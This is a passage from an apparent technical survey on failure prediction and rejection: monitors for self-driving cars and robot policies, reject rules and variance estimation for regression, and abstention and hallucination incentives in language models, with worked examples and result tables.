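Comparison with human driving can label failures of the whole system, whichever part is at fault. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict steering and speed from a camera, and counted a failure when its predictions differed too much from the human driver's steering and speed. A second network predicted whether a failure would happen within the next two seconds.

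The researchers split about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested on the third. Because the driving model had not seen the second part during training, its errors there were realistic examples for the failure predictor. *TRIM* may lack such examples. Its monitor was developed on 700 scenes, which is the size of the standard nuScenes training set, and its detector had probably been trained on that set.

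Hecker and colleagues compared their alarm with handing over control at regular intervals. With humans driving 25% of the time, the alarm improved safety by 154% under the loosest definition of failure (a difference of 10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h) and by 19% under the strictest (5 degrees or 2 km/h). If safety means the inverse of the remaining failures, about 30% of the failures remained under the loose definition and 63% under the strict one, compared with 75% for regular handovers.

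### Predicting disengagements seven seconds ahead

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) predicts disengagements, where an automated car returns control to its driver. The data came from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. Some disengagements were automatic, and in others the safety driver took over after judging the situation too dangerous or complex. The safety drivers were in the cars anyway, so their interventions provided labels at no extra cost.

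Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second sequences from uneventful driving. He used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Three networks each estimated the probability of a disengagement from the last three seconds of one kind of data, and the final score was the average of their estimates.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
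| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed, steering angle, acceleration and rotation | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| The paths the car planned | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined monitor predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate below 15%. A related journal version, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), which combines only camera data and the car's motion, reports over 85% accuracy at the same warning time, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

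Half of Kuhn's test sequences ended in a disengagement, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. Suppose the monitor makes one decision every ten seconds and the car disengages once an hour. A false alarm rate of 15% would produce 54 false alarms an hour, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would precede a disengagement. In practice, the threshold would have to be much stricter, so the monitor would detect fewer disengagements or detect them later.

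The monitor may also be partly detecting difficult kinds of driving rather than impending failures. The uneventful sequences included highways and were faster on average. The network that used only the car's motion typically misclassified uneventful sequences when the car was slow and disengagements when it was fast. A fairer comparison would match each disengagement with uneventful driving at a similar speed on the same kind of road.

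Whether seven seconds is enough depends on the driver. At 50 km/h the car travels about 97 meters in that time, which is enough to stop. But Kuhn cites evidence that a driver who isn't watching the road can take up to half a minute to regain control. *DeepTake* (2020) points out that alerting drivers doesn't guarantee a safe takeover, and uses data from the vehicle, wearable sensors and a survey to predict how drivers will respond. Its model was 96% accurate at predicting whether drivers intended to take over, and 83% accurate at predicting the quality of the takeover. If the model predicts a poor takeover, the car could slow down instead of relying on the driver.

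Some failures come without warning. Kuhn mentions pedestrians who suddenly step into the road. Earlier images can show only that this might happen in such a place.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and other inputs into movements, for example to put a cup on a shelf. Its failures often appear only at the end of a run, so developers label whole runs as successes or failures.

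*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on both successful and failed runs of several tasks. The detector uses the internal features of a general-purpose policy, which follows written instructions, to predict the probability that the current run will fail. The researchers also test it on tasks left out of its training.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful runs. It scores how unusual the policy's inputs and outputs are at each moment, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes during the task. The threshold is set from successful runs with a conformal method, which limits how often such runs trigger an alarm. The method can't guarantee how many failures the detector catches, because it uses no data from failed runs.

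FAIL-Detect learns from successful runs, which is useful when failures are expensive because training requires no failed runs. But this makes it close to a novelty detector, with the same weakness on in-distribution errors. If the robot makes its usual movement and the cup slips anyway, there may be nothing unusual to detect until it is too late. *SAFE* can learn the signs of common failures if the collected runs include them.

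### Is an external monitor independent?

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues distinguishes internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external ones, which act independently of it. Its external category includes monitors that use the model's internal representations, so "independently" can mean only that the monitor is a separate component. In the systems above, the monitor and the model have a lot in common:

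| Monitor | Input in operation | Source of the labels | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daftry and colleagues | The drone's own forward camera | Stereo camera | Separate flights in similar forests |
| Hecker and colleagues | The driving model's camera, speed and steering data | Human driver | Another third of the same dataset |
| Rahman and colleagues | The detector's last feature layer | Annotations | Another fifth of the same dataset |
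| *TRIM* | The detector's early features | Annotations | Probably the detector's training scenes |
| Kuhn | The car's camera, motion and planned paths | Safety driver or the car's safety system | Drives by the same test fleet |

If low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, a monitor that uses the same camera can't find the pedestrian either. It can still learn that glare makes images unreliable, as the drone's monitor did with overexposed frames. A pedestrian who blends into the background of an otherwise clear image is a worse case, because nothing indicates a problem to either network. Shared training data has a similar effect, because neither network has trained on a type of vehicle that is missing from the dataset.

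The labels can also share the perception system's weaknesses. The drone's stereo camera corrects errors in estimating distance from a single view, but bright sun can overexpose both systems, and an error they share is labeled "correct". A safety driver is a more independent source of labels because the driver can notice a danger that none of the car's sensors registered.

A safety analyst shouldn't multiply the perception model's failure rate by the error detector's as if the two were independent, because both can fail on the same inputs. A detection rate measured on the model's real errors already accounts for these shared failures, but only for conditions in the test data.

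A monitor can predict common errors better when it shares more of the perception network's layers. Kuhn built a monitor that predicts which pixels a segmentation network gets wrong. Reusing the segmentation network's feature layers raised the monitor's AUROC by 4.8% compared with training it from scratch. However, the monitor then also lacks any information those layers fail to represent.

Predicting failures doesn't always require access to a model's internal features, though. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car. A monitor using LaneSegNet's internal features predicted inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.780, while one using only the finished map reached 0.825. Adding the internal features to the second monitor did not clearly improve it. This fits with the strong performance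 of the box count on KITTI, so papers proposing internal monitors should compare them with the best output-based monitor.

Another way to gain independence is to train a second model for the same task and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. Kuhn describes work by Fridman and colleagues that compared a Tesla's steering with the output of a separately trained network and predicted disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. On the BMW data, the method did worse than Kuhn's simplest monitor, which used only the car's motion. Using a different kind of sensor during operation would provide stronger independence, but *TRIM* notes that adding sensors just for monitoring isn't always worth the cost.

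### Wrong outputs and failed missions

Even a perfect version of *TRIM* would raise an alarm in 15% of the test frames, although the car that recorded them was driving normally under human control. Many missed objects are harmless, even in the corridor ahead of the car, because they are moving away or the detector finds them in the next frame.

Disagreement with a human driver is also an imperfect sign of failure. Hecker and colleagues found that their driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no route information. If the human turned right and the model would have gone straight, the model counted as wrong even if the road ahead was clear. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash.

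The definition of failure can change how well a monitor appears to work. Advani and colleagues tested two monitors for VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. One used VAD's internal planning features, and the other used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor.

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | Motion, command and planned path |
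| --- | --- | --- |
| Path differs from the human's by more than 2 meters on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Final direction differs by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Path touches the road boundary when the human's didn't | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Path comes within 1 meter of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 |

Both monitors did worst at predicting near-collisions, the failures that matter most. The high scores for predicting direction errors are misleading. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", reached 0.795 because direction errors are more common in turns. On strongly curved paths, no monitor did much better than chance. The tests used recordings, so the car never drove the planned paths and nobody knows which would have ended in a collision.

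Learning to predict failed missions directly is difficult because they are rare. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) splits the problem in two:

p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ,

where z is the sensor data, f is a navigation failure and φ is a set of features describing the likely perception errors. The second factor can be learned from perception errors, which are common. The first requires only enough experience to learn which kinds of error cause trouble.

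For example, suppose a robot has a 20% chance of overlooking an obstacle in an image. If 5% of such errors lead to a collision, and the collision risk is 0.1% when the robot doesn't make this error, the total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%. A planner could compare this figure with the risk on another route, which it couldn't do with the 20% alone. The method assumes that φ captures everything in the image that matters for the mission. If φ records that an obstacle is hard to detect but not whether it is a bush or a wall, the estimated risk will be too high for a bush and too low for a wall.

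## Rejecting continuous predictions and estimating their error

Hecker and colleagues had to choose how many degrees of steering error counted as a failure, and their alarm looked much better under a loose definition than under a strict one. The same choice arises in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a distance, a position or a drug dose. These predictions are almost never exactly right, so no natural line separates correct predictions from errors. Developers can either set a tolerance and treat larger errors as failures, or estimate how large each error will be.

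### Setting a tolerance

The right error tolerance depends on how the prediction will be used. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in images of a landing approach, from which software can calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be several kilometers away and less than ten pixels wide, so an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of meters. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because some images had much larger errors, for example when something hid the runway. Two pixels matter less when the runway is close, so a limit on the position error in meters would be better than a fixed limit in pixels.

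If a prediction counts as right when its error is within a set tolerance, the measures and binomial bounds for classification apply unchanged. Failure predictors also work. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) mentions one that predicts whether the error at a pixel exceeds a set limit in optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

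But a tolerance doesn't account for how far a prediction misses. Suppose the error on input A is always 3 meters, while the error on input B is zero 95% of the time and 20 meters the rest of the time. With a tolerance of 2 meters, A always fails and B fails 5% of the time, so a rule based on the tolerance would reject A first. The average squared error is 9 for A and 20 for B, so a rule based on squared error would reject B first. Squared error gives the better order if a 3-meter error is only a nuisance but a 20-meter error causes a collision.

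### The best rule for squared error

Let m(x) be the average true value for inputs that look like x, and let the variance v(x) be the average squared distance of those true values from m(x). If the model predicts f(x), its expected squared error is

v(x) + (f(x) − m(x))².

The second term is the squared bias. If a rejection carries a penalty of c, in the same squared units, the system should reject x when this sum exceeds c. An ideal regressor predicts m(x) and has no bias, so it should reject x when the variance exceeds c. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves this and shows that rejecting the inputs with the highest variance is also best when the developer fixes the share of inputs to reject. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%, so ranking inputs by variance gives the same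 order as Chow's rule.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the cost of rejection vary by input. The system compares v(x) with c(x), so an input with a high variance may still be worth accepting if reviewing it is expensive.

Suppose half of the inputs have a variance of 1, 30% have a variance of 4 and 20% have a variance of 25. The ideal regressor's mean squared error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.7. Rejecting the last group lowers it to (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.8 = 2.125.

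Now suppose the regressor isn't ideal and predicts 5 too high on a fifth of the first group, which is 10% of all inputs. Their variance is still 1, but their expected squared error is 1 + 5² = 26, the highest of all. A score that measures only variance treats them as the safest inputs:

| Share rejected | Mean squared error, ranking by variance | Mean squared error, ranking by variance plus squared bias |
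| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 5.25 | 5.13 |
| 30% | 5.43 | 2.29 |

With the variance score, raising the rejection rate from 20% to 30% increases the error, because the system discards inputs with an error of 4 and keeps those with an error of 26.

### Training the regressor and the reject rule together

Better training can remove bias but not variance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, prove that joint training can get stuck with bias that could have been removed. If the regressor starts out badly biased in some region, the reject rule learns to reject that region. The regressor then gets no training signal there, so the bias remains, even if the region has little noise and is easy to learn.

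Cheng and colleagues train the regressor and the reject rule together using a smoother version of the loss, and prove that the best solution under this version is also the best under the original. Li, Liu and colleagues object that the proofs must also assume that the chosen type of model can represent the ideal regressor and reject rule. The objection looks right, since a straight line can't match a curved average however well it is fitted.

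Their alternative is to train the regressor on all the data and then fit a separate model to its squared errors on held-out data. A simple version of this is compared below with SelectiveNet, which trains both parts together. The table gives the mean squared error on accepted inputs when each system rejects about 30% of inputs.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet | Separate error predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
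| Concrete | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Parkinson's disease | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| Energy | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The differences on the concrete and energy datasets are small compared with the variation in SelectiveNet's results, so each approach clearly wins on one dataset. In another test, each rejection counted as a loss of 2. A version that averaged the held-out errors of similar inputs was the only method that had a lower loss on every dataset than rejecting all inputs.

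### Predicting the variance

Many networks output a variance σ² along with their prediction μ. Training usually minimizes

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the true value. For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network should learn to predict how large its errors are. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, explain why it often doesn't. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, noise included. The training errors then approach zero, and the predicted variances follow them.

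If all the variances shrank by the same factor, their ranking would stay the same, and a developer could correct the values using held-out data. Jordahn and colleagues found that many existing methods did well after this correction. They propose keeping the trained network fixed, then fitting the variance on held-out data with a linear model that uses activations from several layers. On most of the molecular properties they tested, this gave a better likelihood score than training the network to predict the value and variance together. The score measures how well the predicted distribution fits the true values, so it doesn't measure how much rejecting predictions would reduce the error.

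Joint training can also make the predictions themselves worse. The gradient of the loss above with respect to the prediction μ is (μ − y)/σ². If a network has an error of 0.4 on one example and 0.01 on another, and its predicted variances equal the squared errors, the gradient is 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 for the bad prediction and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the good one. Training therefore concentrates on the example the network already predicts well. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network this way on a sine curve with very little noise. It still hadn't learned the curve after 10 million updates, while ordinary squared-error training needed about 100,000.

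A high predicted variance can therefore mean that training gave an input too little weight, even if the input has little noise. Rejecting it is still sensible, but better training could have avoided the error. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β), treating this factor as a constant during training. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the predicted mean the same gradient as squared error. They generally found 0.5 to be the best compromise.

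### Ensembles and nearest neighbors

An ensemble adds the disagreement between its networks to the average of their predicted variances. If two networks estimate a distance at 10 and 14 meters, each with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 12 meters with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Disagreement can reveal bias when the networks are wrong in different ways, but not when they all predict too high by the same amount. For optical flow, Ilg and colleagues got their best ensemble results when every member predicted its own variance. A single network that produced several candidate answers, with a second network to merge them, did slightly better and was much faster.

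Denis and colleagues predict a value by averaging the true values of its k nearest neighbors in the training data, and estimate the variance by averaging the squared errors at those same neighbors. These errors include any bias of the fitted model, so the estimate covers part of the error that a pure variance score misses. However, errors on training examples tend to be smaller than errors on new data, which is why Li, Liu and colleagues use held-out data.

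The variance estimate doesn't have to come from the same kind of model as the prediction. With random forests for both, rejecting half of the inputs halved the error on the airfoil data. With support vector machines for both, the error on the fish toxicity data didn't fall steadily as more inputs were rejected. The error did fall steadily when Denis and colleagues kept the same predictions but estimated the variance with a random forest.

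### Thresholds for a fixed budget or a maximum error

A developer who is willing to reject 30% of inputs needs only unlabeled data to set the threshold. With 999 unlabeled inputs, Li, Liu and colleagues would use the 700th smallest estimated error as the threshold. A new input then has at least a 70% chance of being accepted, averaged over possible samples of the 999 inputs. This holds even if the error estimates are worthless, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the errors on accepted inputs.

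Setting a maximum error is harder. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Jiang, Zhao and Wang for minimizing the rejection rate at a required error level. A statistical guarantee on the mean squared error must also account for rare, very large errors. If one accepted prediction in 5,000 is off by 1,000 meters, these errors alone add 200 to the mean squared error, yet a sample of 1,000 accepted predictions has an 82% chance of containing none of them. A guarantee therefore needs either a limit on how large an error can be or a tolerance that classes each error as acceptable or not.

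### Sparsification and error-retention curves

Researchers in optical flow and depth estimation often evaluate error estimates with a sparsification curve. They remove the most uncertain pixels first and plot the average error of the remaining pixels. An oracle curve removes the pixels with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves, known as AUSE, is smaller when the uncertainty ranking is better. *Shifts*, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting how vehicles will move, uses a different evaluation method.

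*Shifts* (2021) uses error-retention curves, which show the average error over all inputs when each rejected prediction is replaced with the true value. The table shows both curves for the three groups with variances of 1, 4 and 25.

| Share rejected | Sparsification, by variance | Sparsification, at random | Retention, by variance | Retention, at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
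| 20% | 2.125 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 3.35 |

A sparsification curve corresponds to selective risk, and a retention curve corresponds to the silent failure rate. The retention curve falls even with random rejection, because it is computed as if a fallback with zero error replaced each rejected prediction.

Like the perfect-ordering curve for classifiers, the oracle curve is usually impossible to achieve. If the errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1 at every input, the oracle lowers the mean squared error to 0.14 at 50% coverage, while any score computed from the input leaves it at 1.

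The uncertainty score also has to match the error measure. *A Benchmark and a Baseline for Robust Multi-view Depth Estimation* (2022) draws sparsification curves for relative error, so estimating 11 meters for a wall 10 meters away counts as an error of 0.1. An uncertainty score in meters would tend to reject distant objects first, even if their relative errors were small.

### Why a prediction interval isn't a reject rule

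A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The simplest conformal method measures errors on held-out data, finds the margin that 90% of them fall within, and extends every prediction by that margin in both directions. If the errors in the three groups follow bell curves, the margin is about 4. The intervals contain the true value more than 99.9% of the time in the first group, 95% in the second and 58% in the third. They are all equally wide, so their width can't be used to decide to reject the third group.

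Other methods produce wider intervals for harder inputs, and a system can reject the widest. But the 90% coverage guarantee may not hold for the intervals that remain. If 80% of the intervals are narrow and contain the true value 88% of the time, and the rest are wide and contain it 98% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. When the system rejects the wide intervals, coverage falls to 88%.

An interval can also be useful even when the prediction is not rejected. If an obstacle is between 24 and 36 meters away, a car can brake as if it were at 24. The same interval would be useless for parking, so whether to reject the prediction depends on the task as well as the interval's width.

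### Rejecting forecasts

Interval width did badly in a 2026 forecasting test. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how a forecast's error will rank among the errors for the same series. A rank of 0.9 means about 90% of the other errors are smaller. The model uses only features of the recent data, such as trend and seasonality, so it can reject a forecast before it is computed.

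The table gives the average relative error (sMAPE) of one forecasting network at a target rejection rate of 40%. "Recent error spread" rejects series whose recent errors varied most. The learned model was adjusted using earlier data from the same collection.

| Data | No rejection | Interval width | Recent error spread | Learned model | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
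| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| M1 collection, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

On the monthly tourism data, rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals was worse than rejecting nothing. If the system rejected exactly 40% of forecasts, those it rejected had an average error of about 0.23, compared with 0.325 for those it kept. Mismatched units may be part of the reason, since a series with large values can have wide intervals but small relative errors.

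The learned model may also have a weakness because it ranks errors within each series. The worst forecast for a very stable series gets a high rank even if its error is tiny, so a single threshold for all series could reject that forecast and keep a much worse one from an erratic series. The results suggest this didn't matter much here, but it could in a collection where some series are far harder to predict than others.

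### Tests under realistic shift

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested 90% prediction intervals on 12 image datasets, after adjusting them to contain the true value for exactly 90% of validation images. The intervals still contained the true value close to 90% of the time on two synthetic datasets without a distribution shift, but none of the five standard methods reached 90% on the six real datasets.

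One synthetic task was to count the cells in an image. The training images had 50 to 150 cells, and the test images had 1 to 200. When a network predicted its own variance, its prediction intervals contained the true count only about 54% of the time, and rejecting the images with the highest predicted variance barely helped. Rejecting images whose features were unlike those of the training images raised this to 89%, but it meant rejecting 46% of the images.

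The same method did much worse on heart ultrasound images. The network learned to estimate left ventricle volume from images of contracted hearts, but the test images showed relaxed hearts, which hold more blood. The system rejected about 29% of the images, yet the share of correct intervals rose only from 73% to 75%, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that the remaining predictions are safe.

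The brain tumor data are closer to an ordinary test, because the researchers divided the scans at random. Even there, the standard methods' intervals contained the true value somewhat less than 90% of the time, possibly because slices of the same scan, like frames of the same video, aren't independent.

### Monitoring the runway network

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor for their runway network. It breaks down the network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns and checks which ones are present. It used about 34 of them to separate images with a runway from images without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping the originals so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame.

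This monitor could catch a failure of the earlier step that finds the runway and crops the image around it. The paper calls the task out-of-model-scope detection, but Guérin and colleagues' definition of that term would require checking whether individual predictions are accurate, which the test doesn't do. The test therefore doesn't show whether the monitor can distinguish a 1-pixel error from a 20-pixel error when the runway is in view. A sparsification curve on the ordinary test images would help to show this.

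## Abstention by language models

In regression, a developer can measure how far off a prediction is. A language model answers in free text, and people may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. The reject option can also be part of the model's own output, as when it answers "I don't know". Researchers use the word "abstention" both for this and for cases where a separate rule withholds the answer.

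### What counts as a wrong answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. About a third of such biographies would count as errors, although 98% of all the claims are true. Rejecting a biography because of one false date also withholds 19 true claims.

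Whether an answer is wrong can depend on information outside the text. If someone asks about phones and the model describes cellphones, the answer is wrong only if the person meant landlines.

Many benchmarks avoid these problems by asking for short answers. SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions, and a second language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Four of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use language models as graders. Such graders also make mistakes, sometimes marking long wrong answers as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if the training reward also favors length and confidence, models learn to produce detailed fabrications.

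A lenient grader also distorts the evaluation of confidence scores. If the grader marks 20 wrong answers as correct, rejecting them for low confidence counts as 20 false rejections instead of 20 detected errors.

### Five confidence scores

**Token probability.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This can understate the model's confidence in a fact, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. If "1932" and "It opened in 1932" each have a probability of 0.35, the model has a 70% chance of answering 1932, but each wording scores only 0.35. In multiple-choice tests the answer is a single letter, so its probability works like softmax confidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

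A user can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can evaluate their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Results are worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark. Stated confidence can't reveal a mistake that also misleads the model's self-assessment.

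**Agreement among samples.** Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a clear warning that the model's answers may be wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such arbitrary, shifting answers confabulations.

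**Semantic entropy.** This score groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge's opening year five times:

| Five sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "1934", "In 1927" | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
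| Five wordings of 1932 | 5 | 0 |
| Five different years | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

Without the grouping, all three rows would score 1.61, because no two answers have the same wording. Grouping usually requires another model call, which can wrongly merge different answers or split equivalent ones.

The second row scores 0 even if the bridge opened in 1934. More samples help only when a wrong answer varies between samples. If a model gives the same wrong year 80% of the time, two samples both give it 64% of the time and five samples all give it 33% of the time. If it gives that year every time, sampling cannot reveal the error. This can happen when the training text repeats a misconception, or when the model represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes tokens instead of letters.

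**Activation probes.** A probe is a small failure predictor that uses the language model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is right. Unlike the other four scores, it is trained on graded answers, so it can catch a consistent error whose activations resemble those behind earlier mistakes. It will miss a falsehood that the model represents the same way as a fact. It also requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give users of their commercial models.

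### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts seen only once is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed.

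Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but nine of the ten benchmarks in the review give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question exam, correctly answers the 60 questions on which it has high confidence, and abstains on the other 40. A second model gives the same 60 answers but also guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. With one point per correct answer, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, although the second made 30 errors and the first made none. If the exam also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the second model's score falls to 40.

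In general, if a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore pays when

p > L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule expressed in exam points.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
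| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its guessing as students do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how much the instructions matter by giving SimpleQA to two OpenAI models:

| Instructions | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
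| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None about scoring | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None about scoring | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Make your best guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Make your best guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

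The two GPT-5-mini rows also show how well the model chose which questions to abstain on. Compared with guessing, its default behavior removed about 73% of the errors and 27% of the correct answers. Even so, 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Four models in February 2026

The same paper tested an agreement check on four larger models. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. The system returns the first answer if the model judges them consistent and abstains otherwise. The rates below are calculated from the published SimpleQA scores, and rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

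| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check | Selective risk, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 1% | 28% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 7% | 47% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 4% | 49% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 33% | 45% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, so its remaining errors were probably more consistent. Most errors that remained after the check were wrong answers that the model gave twice, though the model may also have judged some differing answers to be consistent.

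The check also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would discourage developers from using it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. With a penalty of zero, the model used the check to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

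According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. That would mean it answered nearly 39% of all the questions incorrectly and abstained on only about 5%.

### Objections to the incentive argument

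Some researchers think better incentives can't solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for everything else. The two claims are compatible because an abstention also fails to match the true answer, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

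Human ratings, like benchmarks, create bad incentives. Developers train models on these ratings, and raters tend to prefer responses that agree with their own views. Changing how benchmarks score abstention would not change that preference.

Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports an economic objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. He expects users to leave a chatbot that admits ignorance even 30% of the time, and thinks measuring uncertainty could greatly increase costs. The agreement check, for example, takes three model calls instead of one. But SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so the abstention rates in the table are probably higher than everyday users would see.

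Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could learn to follow stated penalties and still misjudge the stakes when a user asks about an elevator's capacity without stating one.

The four-model experiment shows which scoring rules favor an existing fix, but it doesn't show that new rules would change how companies train models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rewards affect abstention. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. A benchmark influences training less, because it acts only through developers' decisions.

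### Guarantees for accepted answers

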